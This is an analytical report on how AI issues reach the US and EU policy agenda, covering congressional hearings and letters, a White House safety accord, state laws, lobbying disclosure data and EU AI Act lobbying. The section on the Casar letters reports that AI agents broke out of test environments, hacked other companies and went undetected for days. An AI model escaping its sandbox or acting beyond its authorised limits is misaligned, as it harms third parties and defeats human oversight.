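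Alongside the public hearings of 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, bypassed the committees and, with one other Democrat and two Republicans, convened nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. They were closed to the press and public. The first brought Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg together with union and civil rights leaders. Later sessions covered work, elections, privacy and copyright, and the eighth dealt with "doomsday scenarios". The forums covered a wider range of risks than Blumenthal's hearings and included more groups. But there are only participants' prepared statements and no transcript, so nobody can study the forums the way Leach studied the hearings. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in AI research spending and left most of the lawmaking to committees.

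### Party leaders and the Casar letters

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). On 10 August Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 18 other House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings immediately. Their letter (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) described an OpenAI model that had reportedly roamed the internet undetected for days, and three Anthropic incidents that the company had missed for months. The signatories called these incidents a possible warning of a much larger catastrophe and also raised the loss of millions of jobs. They wanted the chief executives to testify under oath, and independent experts to testify too.

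*Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, so Johnson did not have to refuse a hearing. Garbarino drew attention to an AI cyberattack within weeks, while Casar could only write a letter. Johnson had also met in June with Altman, who was urging Congress to fund AI testing rather than require approval of models. Johnson called the meeting productive and described a "light touch" framework.

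Casar and colleagues sent separate letters to the companies, with 23 numbered questions and a deadline of 24 August. Both companies replied, but on 2 September Casar called the answers insufficient (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Neither company had released the logs, and Anthropic had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. Casar asked for fuller replies by 15 September, but again had no power to compel them.

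This looks like what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision, but the letters do not prove that Johnson kept the subject off the agenda to protect the companies. The House is usually in recess in August, and committees may have been looking into the incidents privately. Johnson's public position offers a simpler explanation. In March, he said the country would win the AI race if government resisted "the siren song of control" and industry acted as a patriotic partner (Elkind, *Johnson says US will win AI race*, 2026).

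Johnson and other House Republican leaders were willing to legislate on AI using a text from their own side. On 20 March, the day the White House released an AI framework, the Speaker, the majority leader and three committee chairs promised to act on it, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). In June, Johnson expected House Republicans to release their own framework within a day, after more than a year of work led by Jay Obernolte, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026).

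### The White House

A president can rank AI risks without a hearing or a vote. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of military, national security and civilian government systems (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

On 29 September Trump took up the risk in Casar's letter by another route. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The signatories were Amodei, Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control that companies should establish:

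- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and aim to stop models from breaking into systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

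The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Mascellino mentions no penalty, deadline or requirement to publish audit results. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would make audits compulsory.

Supporters presented the accord as proof that the industry could govern itself. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump compared it to a constitution, and the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei was more guarded, telling reporters it was only "a start", though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* also quotes him as saying that by working with the president "we can win safely".

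Basu's own, more critical reading is that the accord made self-regulation Washington's answer to an alarming series of safety failures. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This matters for the design because two of the four layers consist of company staff and a third is a committee of the company's board. At the April roundtable, the law professor Spencer Overton had already argued that voters trust the people they elected, not companies, to protect them.

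The choice of venue changed who could take part, whatever the companies' motives for signing. Open Magazine names the six company leaders at the meeting and no member of Congress. The hearing Casar proposed would have included independent experts and required public answers. The accord gives the outside role to auditors and leaves later discussions to the companies. The accord deals with hacking by AI models, but the risks Mascellino lists from it do not include job losses, which Casar raised in the same letter.

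Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order covers official documents and communications, and Basu adds that Trump asked Congress to write the term into law. Researchers had generally used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. Using it for every AI product could make it harder to tell whether an official is discussing an extinction risk or a benefits chatbot. It may also distort attention counts, since a search for "artificial intelligence" could miss new federal documents.

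### State legislators and party lines

While Congress was doing little about AI, state legislators passed laws on it, at first with much support from both parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, examined why that support was fragile. They emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also traced four cases of enacted regulation through committee testimony, debates and votes.

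The survey found wide agreement on general principles. Sixty-five per cent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI now rather than wait, with no significant difference between parties. Seventy-three per cent, including 70 per cent of Republicans, thought the social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously.

Democrats and Republicans agreed less on specific questions. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans favoured formal government regulation. Fifty-one per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as groups to listen to. Both parties were about equally willing to consult academics on the ethical and social implications of AI.

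The case studies show a similar pattern in actual votes.

| Law | Main problem in the debate | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, tools that assess defendants before trial | Secrecy | Public access to information about the tools | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI in job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Notice and consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois 2021, AI in hiring | Racial bias | Reports on applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
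| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Discrimination | Self-testing and reporting | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several, including discrimination | Pause on purchases by police and schools | Republicans divided |

Idaho's bill began as a measure against racial bias. Opponents in committee denied that the tools were biased or said the existing bail system was worse. Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then stressed that nobody could see how the tools weighed each factor. The bill left committee by a narrow margin, and legislators removed the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. The committee's resistance shifted the law's focus from bias to secrecy. The bill's most active supporter, the American Bail Coalition, represents companies that lose customers when courts release defendants without bail.

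Jacobson and colleagues call one of the sponsors' tactics "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and familiar arguments involved in a subject such as education or policing. Because AI did not yet belong to an established subsystem, sponsors could attach it to whichever subject divided the parties least. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which weakened the usual partisan disagreement over crime. Six academics testified for the bill, and only two industry witnesses testified against it. The previous year's insurance bill had no academic witnesses, and insurers and business groups were on the opposite side from civil rights and consumer groups.

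These comparisons cannot separate the causes because the two Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses and remedy. The survey had a response rate of about 2 per cent and predates ChatGPT. The researchers studied only laws that passed, so they missed any bills that partisanship had killed. They rely largely on other people's research to argue that the period of cooperation has been ending since 2022.

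Even so, their findings suggest one reason discrimination, a common concern in state committee reports, is so rarely the main subject of the federal AI bills that Steptoe tracks. When legislators frame an AI harm as racial bias, Republicans tend to treat it as part of an older dispute, and Republicans chair the committees of the current House. Democratic majorities in the states can still act on it, as Colorado's did, unless Congress preempts them with a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject.

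## What do lobbying records show about who pushes which AI issues?

Committee chairs, party leaders and White House officials have many of their conversations about AI in private, so the fullest public record of who is talking to them comes from lobbyists' own reports. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires paid federal lobbyists to register and to file a quarterly report, the LD-2, which anyone can download. The reports show which organisation is paying, roughly how much, and what subjects its lobbyists worked on. They do not have to show what the client wanted, so two companies lobbying against each other can file reports with the same wording.

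### Who must report, and what

Someone counts as a lobbyist for a client if they are paid, contact covered officials more than once, and spend at least 20 per cent of their working time for that client on lobbying over any three months. Preparing for a contact counts as lobbying. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and White House staff, senior political appointees, and generals and admirals, but not most career civil servants.

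The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives the thresholds in force since January 2025. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 for lobbying in a quarter. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. Both have 45 days to register and must then file a lobbying report (form LD-2) every quarter.

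| Part of the LD-2 | What the filer enters | What the filer need not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The organisation paying for the lobbying | |
| Money | A firm's income from the client, or an organisation's own expenses, to the nearest $10,000 | How much went on each subject |
| General issue | One or more standard codes, such as trade or taxes (AI has no code) | |
| Specific issues | Free text, with bill numbers where there are any | Whether the client was for or against, and how much time each issue took |
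| Bodies contacted | House, Senate and named agencies | Which members, offices or staff |
| Lobbyists | Names, plus certain government jobs that new lobbyists held in the past 20 years | Who spoke to whom |
| Foreign interests | Certain foreign entities with a stake in the work | |

The dollar amounts in lobbying reports are imprecise. A firm that earned $5,700 from a client reports $10,000, and anything under $5,000 appears only as "less than $5,000". Organisations may also choose between the Act's definition of lobbying and definitions from tax law, which include state lobbying and appeals to the public, so two companies that did identical work can report different sums.

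Senior people can also lobby without being named in the records. In one of the Clerk's examples, a defence contractor's chief executive flies to Washington to discuss a contract with an official. The company must report the cost of the trip and a share of the executive's salary, but not the executive's name, because the executive spends less than 20 per cent of their time lobbying. The same rule would have applied to OpenAI when Sam Altman met Speaker Johnson in June 2026.

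Much influence falls outside the Act. Testimony at a hearing and written comments to an agency do not count as lobbying contacts, and super PAC donations appear in election filings instead. Consultants who only advise need not register. Ian Kalin, who runs the AI defence company TurbineOne, told Bloomberg Government that he used the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for advice on messaging, but the firm is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so its fee is not public. Data-centre companies also work through the meetings where grid operators and their members write electricity market rules, which LD-2 reports do not cover.

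The lobbying record is fairly accurate within its limits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, checks a random sample of reports each year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94 per cent of reports and the issue codes in 87 per cent. About 22 per cent of reports may have left out a lobbyist's past government job, which matters for studying how staff move from Congress to industry. The law does not require GAO to look for people who never registered, or to check that the reports cover all lobbying.

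### How researchers count AI lobbyists

Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) wrote *Generative Influence* for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter rules on AI. The report counts AI lobbyists from 2020 to 2025. Its method is typical, and the count depends on choices they made at each step.

Public Citizen's Tanglis and O'Grady downloaded lobbying reports from the House Clerk's database. Because the reports have no code for AI, they searched the free text for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few other terms, such as facial recognition. Ninety per cent of the lobbyists they found for 2025 matched on AI or a variant of it. Bloomberg Government's analysts use a longer list that includes GPUs (the chips that train AI models), robotics, the internet of things and smart glasses, so they would count a filing on warehouse robots that Public Citizen would miss. Tanglis and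 O'Grady acknowledge that any keyword search undercounts. A company that lobbied on data centres but wrote "energy infrastructure" does not appear in their figures.

Next they merged subsidiaries into their parent companies so that one corporate group would not count as several clients. They added Waymo, the self-driving car company, to Google, and Red Hat to IBM.

Totals for AI lobbying depend most on what one counts. If one lobbyist mentions AI in reports for five clients, a count of people gives one, and a count of lobbyist-client pairs gives five.

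| What is counted | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who lobbied on AI at least once | 1,332 | 3,570 | 168% |
| Lobbyist-client pairs | 1,672 | 6,110 | 265% |
| Clients that lobbied on AI | just over 300 | more than 1,000 | more than threefold |

The number of AI lobbyists grew 2.68-fold from 2022 to 2025, and the average number of clients with an interest in AI per lobbyist grew 1.36-fold, from 1.26 to 1.71. Together, these increases produced the 3.65-fold rise in lobbyist-client pairs. Tanglis and O'Grady prefer to count pairs because a count of lobbyists doesn't rise when an established lobbyist takes on more AI work. That is reasonable, but pairs are a weak measure of effort, because a lobbyist who raised AI once counts the same as one who worked on nothing else all year.

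Some of the growth also comes from relabelling existing work. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech industry group, said that anyone already lobbying on tech policy has "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). A company that wrote "emerging technologies" in 2022 and "artificial intelligence" in 2025 may have been lobbying on much the same issues. We don't know how much of the rise this explains, but it can hardly explain all of it, since AI lobbyists went from 11 to 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists in three years.

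The last step is to check the matches by hand. *Feeling the Elephant*, an analysis by cainhillier at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub in Britain, tried to sort LD-2 reports from the Senate's database by AI issue. A search for federal preemption of state AI laws returned almost nothing useful, because nearly all the filings from before mid-2025 were about banks and other financial institutions. A search for "safety" mixed filings about protecting children from harmful content with filings about preventing AI systems from acting against their makers' wishes. Without a manual check, a rise in lobbying about social media could be mistaken for a surge of interest in AI safety.

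### Who the clients are

Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 (82 per cent) of the 6,110 pairs in 2025. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55, Intuit, which makes tax software, with 51, and Amazon with 48. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 31 largest clients that Tanglis and O'Grady list.

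The 82 per cent covers groups with competing interests. Software and services companies make up less than a third of the corporate pairs, which also include hospitals, retailers, film studios and electric utilities. Some of these groups want protection from AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect its members' copyrights, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The songwriters' body ASCAP spent more on outside lobbyists than Anthropic, Apple or the chipmaker AMD.

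The figure is better evidence of which interests are missing. When a harm costs some company money, as the use of copyrighted songs to train a model does, there are well-funded lobbyists on both sides. People scattered across the country who suffer a harm such as a mistaken refusal of benefits have to rely on the other 18 per cent of clients. Those clients sometimes hire the same firms as industry. Holland & Knight lobbied for both Waymo and the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the tech industry. Paul Stimers, a partner at the firm, attended one of Schumer's closed discussions of AI while working for the nonprofit.

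### What Microsoft's $60,000 bought

In the last quarter of 2024, a Washington firm then called West Front Strategies reported $60,000 in income from Microsoft. cainhillier found that its three lobbyists were all lawyers. One had worked for Democrats in Congress, including Senator Klobuchar, another had spent eight years with the Republican leader Mitch McConnell, and the third had spent five years at the Department of Justice.

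The filing has three sections. The first lists seven subjects: emerging technologies, AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, a law that shields websites from liability for what users post, privacy, and government surveillance. The second covers antitrust, and the third names two patent bills. One sum covers all these issues and nobody has to divide it among them, which researchers call bundling.

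Microsoft's filing does not show how much of its $60,000 in lobbying spending went to AI, so an analyst has to choose a rule for estimating it. Attributing the whole filing to AI gives $60,000. Dividing the money equally among the ten subjects gives $6,000. Dividing it first among the three sections and then among the seven subjects in the first gives about $2,900. The highest estimate is about twenty times the lowest, and the filing gives no basis for choosing among them. The lobbyists may have spent the whole quarter on patents, or used discussions of cloud computing to bring up AI.

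The filing is also hard to sort by risk. cainhillier's chart put it under "safety and risk", although no AI safety issue is on the list.

Outside lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38 per cent more than a year earlier. Bloomberg Government attributes the whole sum to AI but notes that some of it may have been for other issues, so the total may overstate what these firms earned from AI work. The total also understates what clients spent on influencing AI policy, because it leaves out spending on their own lobbying staff.

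### Spending in the third quarter of 2026

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

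Meta's spending has hardly changed from $5.8 million in the same quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The AI developers' spending is growing fast from a low base. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, and Meta's include privacy, encryption and children's use of social media.

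POGO's total for the three companies is well above what other reports suggest. Readers can work out its totals for earlier quarters from the growth rates it gives.

| Quarter | Three companies, other reports | Three companies, POGO |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | about $3.8 million | about $4.7 million |
| April to June 2026 | about $4.4 million | about $6.1 million |
| July to September 2026 | almost $6 million | about $7.5 million |

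The 2025 figure in the middle column comes from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), which reported $1.9 million for Nvidia, $1 million for Anthropic and $920,000 for OpenAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. The latest figure comes from *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), published by the Albanian news site 24 Orë. This is a weak source, but its figure fits the pattern.

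POGO's figures are higher every time, which suggests a difference in method, most likely double counting. Suppose a company spends $700,000 on its own lobbyists and $300,000 on an outside firm. The company must report $1 million, because the Clerk's guidance requires it to include what it pays outside firms. The outside firm separately reports its $300,000, so an analyst who adds up every filing with the company's name on it gets $1.3 million. That would produce a gap like the one in the table, though POGO may have had another reason. Both series show spending up by roughly half or more in a year, so the trend does not depend on which is right.

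Adding outside firms' fees to the spending reported by organisations with their own lobbyists would substantially overstate total federal lobbying. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* puts the fees at $2.81 billion in 2025 and the organisations' reported spending at $3.34 billion, which gives $6.16 billion when added. LegiList instead takes the larger of the two figures for each organisation and gets $5.33 billion.

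Other totals differ because they measure different things. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reported $20 million for the first quarter of 2026, covering 11 companies and their trade associations. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) gives a lower figure for the technology industry than the $130 million the same newsroom reported for AI alone. The AI total is higher because it includes record companies and any other client whose lobbyist mentioned AI in a filing.

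Counts of lobbyists also depend on whether they cover every subject or only AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 88 lobbyists on all subjects in the first quarter of 2026, and Meta had 86. Public Citizen found that 45 lobbyists for Google and 55 for Meta worked on AI at some point in 2025.

### Child safety, export controls and frontier safety

Lobbying filings combine spending on different issues, so they can't provide a reliable figure for spending on any one AI risk. They are more useful for showing which companies took an interest in a subject, and when.

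Meta, Google and Microsoft all lobbied on children's online safety bills in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Google had lobbied on at least a dozen AI and children's safety bills in the previous quarter. Steptoe's tracker showed that Congress has also been most active on children's safety. The filings don't show whether the companies wanted those bills to pass, fail or be changed. Many of the bills are mainly about social media, so counting them all as AI lobbying would exaggerate how much companies lobbied over chatbots.

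Export controls show most clearly the problem with lobbying records that omit companies' positions. These controls limit which AI chips American companies may sell abroad, above all to China. Nvidia, AMD and Anthropic have all lobbied on them. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, while Anthropic has argued in public for tighter limits. A count of companies lobbying on export controls includes both and hides their disagreement. Researchers need speeches, letters and testimony to tell which side each company is on.

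Some filers are vaguer still. The firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck described its work for Nvidia as "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry". The Clerk's guidance calls for enough detail to inform the public of the client's specific issues, which that phrase does not seem to provide. Yet the stakes were high. By December 2025 the Trump administration had approved sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, and lawmakers had dropped limits on chip sales from the annual defence bill.

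The safety of frontier models is the hardest of the three subjects to find in lobbying records. Axios reported that Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other things, and that its lobbyists met members of the House and Senate and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. This unusually specific report is evidence that a developer was raising safety standards with officials, but it does not show whether Anthropic wanted compulsory audits, voluntary ones, or a federal standard that would replace state laws.

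A lobbying filing may concern frontier safety without containing the word "safety". Gold reported that AI developers were discussing antitrust with officials in the third quarter of 2026. Those discussions may have been about safety, because one of the bills introduced this year would let developers jointly delay a dangerous model without breaking competition law. They could also have been about a merger or a complaint about a rival. A researcher who searched only for "safety" would miss the entry, while including every mention of antitrust would bring in many unrelated filings.

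Lobbying on data centres is easier to measure because the phrase has only one meaning. Tanglis and O'Grady found 68 lobbyists who mentioned them in 2022 and more than 400 in 2025. They report the growth as both 449 per cent and nearly 500 per cent, but only the second figure fits their counts. By either figure, lobbying on data centres grew much faster than AI lobbying as a whole, in the years when people living near the sites began to complain about power bills and water.

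### The European Union's register

The European Union's Transparency Register covers lobbying of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, which proposes EU laws. It is based on an agreement between the three institutions rather than a statute like the American one. Its main sanction is removal from the register, which bars lobbyists from meeting commissioners and other senior officials.

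Registered organisations name the EU laws they are trying to influence and estimate their yearly lobbying costs within a band. These disclosures are less precise and less frequent than LD-2 filings in the United States. But unlike the United States, the EU requires Commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of the Commission's departments to disclose their meetings with lobbyists, including the date, organisation and subject. Members of the Parliament publish meetings too.

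Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, counted lobbying meetings while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Its report *Byte by Byte* (2023) reported that senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them (87 per cent) with companies and trade associations. That share is close to Public Citizen's 82 per cent for American lobbyist-client pairs, although meetings and pairs are very different units. As with the LD-2, lobbyists need not register a position for or against a bill, but a researcher in Europe can at least find out which official a lobbyist met and ask that official what happened.

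### Does lobbying buy influence?

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in AI lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation", but their figures cannot establish this because Congress was not regulating AI before the surge either. The number of AI lobbyists was flat at about 1,300 from 2020 to 2022. By 2025 it had nearly tripled and, as they say, Congress still had not regulated AI in any meaningful way. Organisations also hire lobbyists when they expect government to act, so the prospect of government action may have caused the increase. Joel Richard, a technology lobbyist, told Bloomberg Government that every sector was trying to secure advantages in the market or win government contracts.

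Political scientists have found it hard to show that lobbying money changes votes, perhaps because that isn't lobbyists' main aim. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them by giving them free research, draft text, and information about how others will vote. Legislators have more goals than time, and this help lets them do more about goals they already had. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with allies, which would be a waste if they were trying to change minds or buy votes.

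In their model, a legislator divides limited effort between issues. Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a month and spends 60 on AI and 40 on housing. A lobbyist supplies 20 hours of useful work on AI. The office can now get through 120 hours of work, as long as at least 20 of them are on AI. It might put 75 hours into AI and 45 into housing. The legislator's opinions haven't changed, but AI gets more attention, and so does housing, because the office moved five of its own hours there. A lobbyist wouldn't give this kind of help to an opponent, who would use it to work against them.

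The theory suits AI policy well. Few members or staff know the subject, so outside expertise is very useful to them, and lobbying firms have hired many of the people who do know it. Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate's AI caucus, now heads AI policy at DLA Piper, whose clients include OpenAI. Bob Goodlatte, a former chair of the House Judiciary Committee, lobbies on AI for publishers and Disney. Under this theory, lobbying matters most before any vote, when a willing member decides whether to spend scarce staff time on chatbots or chip exports. A group with no sympathetic member to help gets little from lobbying, however much money it has.

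But clients also pay for lobbyists' connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator fell by 24 per cent when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. This is a less flattering account of lobbying as help for allies, but it still fits that idea, since lobbyists need access to their allies before they can help them.

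The broadest test of lobbying outcomes is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They asked a sample of Washington lobbyists what they had been working on and followed the resulting 98 issues for four years each. Policy did not change at all on roughly six in ten. The side with more money did not win much more often than the other side. They explain this partly by the makeup of coalitions, which are usually mixed, so a rich company and a poor charity often want the same thing. They also argue that existing policy already reflects the advantages of whoever had influence in the past, so the well-off are often defending what they have.

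Lobbying can be profitable even when it has little influence on policy. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang estimated that energy companies' spending had only a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but that the average return was still more than 130 per cent because the policies were worth so much to the companies. For a company whose value depends on chip exports or liability rules, spending a few million dollars a quarter would make sense even if it changed a policy's chance of becoming law by a fraction of a percentage point.

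*Lobbying and Policy Change* sampled only issues that some lobbyist was already working on. This matters for AI because a risk that nobody hires a lobbyist to raise cannot appear among the 98 issues, and neither can a nondecision of the kind Bachrach and Baratz described. Even if money is only weakly linked to winning once an issue is on the agenda, it could still be strongly linked to which issues get there.

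The few AI outcomes so far are consistent with existing policy having an advantage over proposed changes. In 2025 the president's allies in Congress tried to stop states enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, which large AI companies favoured. Senate Republicans objected, and the provision came out of the tax bill at the last minute, according to Bloomberg Government, despite the companies' spending. Meanwhile dozens of bills that would put new duties on AI companies have stalled, as most bills do. A company that is content without federal rules benefits each time such a bill stalls, whether or not its lobbyists helped stop it.

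## How do companies keep AI issues off the agenda or move them elsewhere?

Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked people who watch companies deal with officials how the AI industry influences American policy (*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, 2024). These observers can describe things that votes and lobbying reports leave out.

### What policy experts say companies do

The researchers held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former; five with academics and researchers; six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation; three with people at EU think tanks; and one with an expert in Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone at a company that develops general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks). They showed each expert a table of possible channels of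 influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy at the time.

| Channel | What it covers | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems, remedies or measurements and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, events and lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and partnerships that shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps | 9 |
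| Status | Officials' deference to executives' expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and the like | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting a process | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Five other channels, including the hiring of former officials, came up in three to six interviews each. Nobody mentioned private threats.

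These figures are expert opinions, not measurements of influence. The sample is small, the researchers found some interviewees through people they knew, and the table may have prompted answers the experts would not have volunteered. The sample also left out companies, and a lobbyist might have described the same meetings as education. The ranking is also dated. In early 2024, only four interviewees called donations important and one more expected them to become so, but the industry's first big super PAC opened the following year.

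Most of the agenda-setting that interviewees described involves companies directing a problem towards somebody else. An AI ethics researcher said that developers keep discussion on generated text and images, so that policing, military and surveillance uses get less scrutiny. When someone raises those uses, the developers reply that such uses belong to another industry. Other interviewees said companies press for rules on each use of AI instead of rules on the underlying models.

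Companies can also choose the terms of a discussion. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A British expert added that a technical discussion shuts out groups with a political stake in the issue but no engineers. Several experts thought that voluntary promises, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, give officials a template for regulation. The White House accord of September 2026 follows the same pattern. Wei and colleagues point out that self-regulation can be useful and that companies that promote it are not necessarily being cynical.

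The interviews also bear on regulatory capture, in which firms use their influence to make regulation serve them instead of the public. Wei and colleagues use the term only when a policy outcome is against the public interest and industry influence caused it. Showing that an outcome is against the public interest is hard when people disagree about what that interest is. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. Most of them did not think American policy had been captured by early 2024.

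Wei's interviewees were mainly afraid of weak rules or none. That differs from the classic account of capture, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971 and which the law professor Dickinson applies to technology in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Dickinson argues that a new rule benefits a few firms while its costs are spread thinly over everyone else, so the few are better organised to shape it. Dickinson therefore expects large technology companies to end up writing the rules meant to restrain them, to the detriment of small competitors, and would leave AI mostly to general law on fraud, negligence and contracts. Only three of Wei's interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought the idea made little sense because training a model can cost a billion dollars, which is enough to keep newcomers out.

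A large company gains when Congress takes up AI, according to Dickinson, but when Congress leaves AI alone, according to the interviewees. Both could be right, about different companies or about the same company at different times.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, classified AI systems by their intended use. Software for screening job applicants or scoring borrowers counted as high-risk, and its provider would have duties to meet. A general-purpose model, which could do both of these tasks and many others, had no clear place in the scheme. In 2022 EU governments began to discuss covering general-purpose systems, and American developers tried to limit that coverage.

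In September 2022, OpenAI argued in a short paper to EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google likewise wanted the main duties to fall on the businesses that use a model for something risky. An EU interviewee told Wei and colleagues about the same strategy of removing the requirements on developers and leaving them on deployers. This would have kept the subject in the law but moved the burden from a handful of developers to the thousands of firms that buy from them. The developers' argument had some merit, since a hospital knows better than OpenAI what it will use a chatbot for, but the hospital can't inspect the training data or repair the model.

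ChatGPT appeared two months after OpenAI's paper, and general-purpose models quickly became the most contested part of the law. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a text with duties specifically for their developers. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for the models instead of binding rules. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Two of Wei's interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister known as a critic of the technology industry. He helped found Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Interviewees also said lobbyists appealed to national interests to win better terms for local companies.

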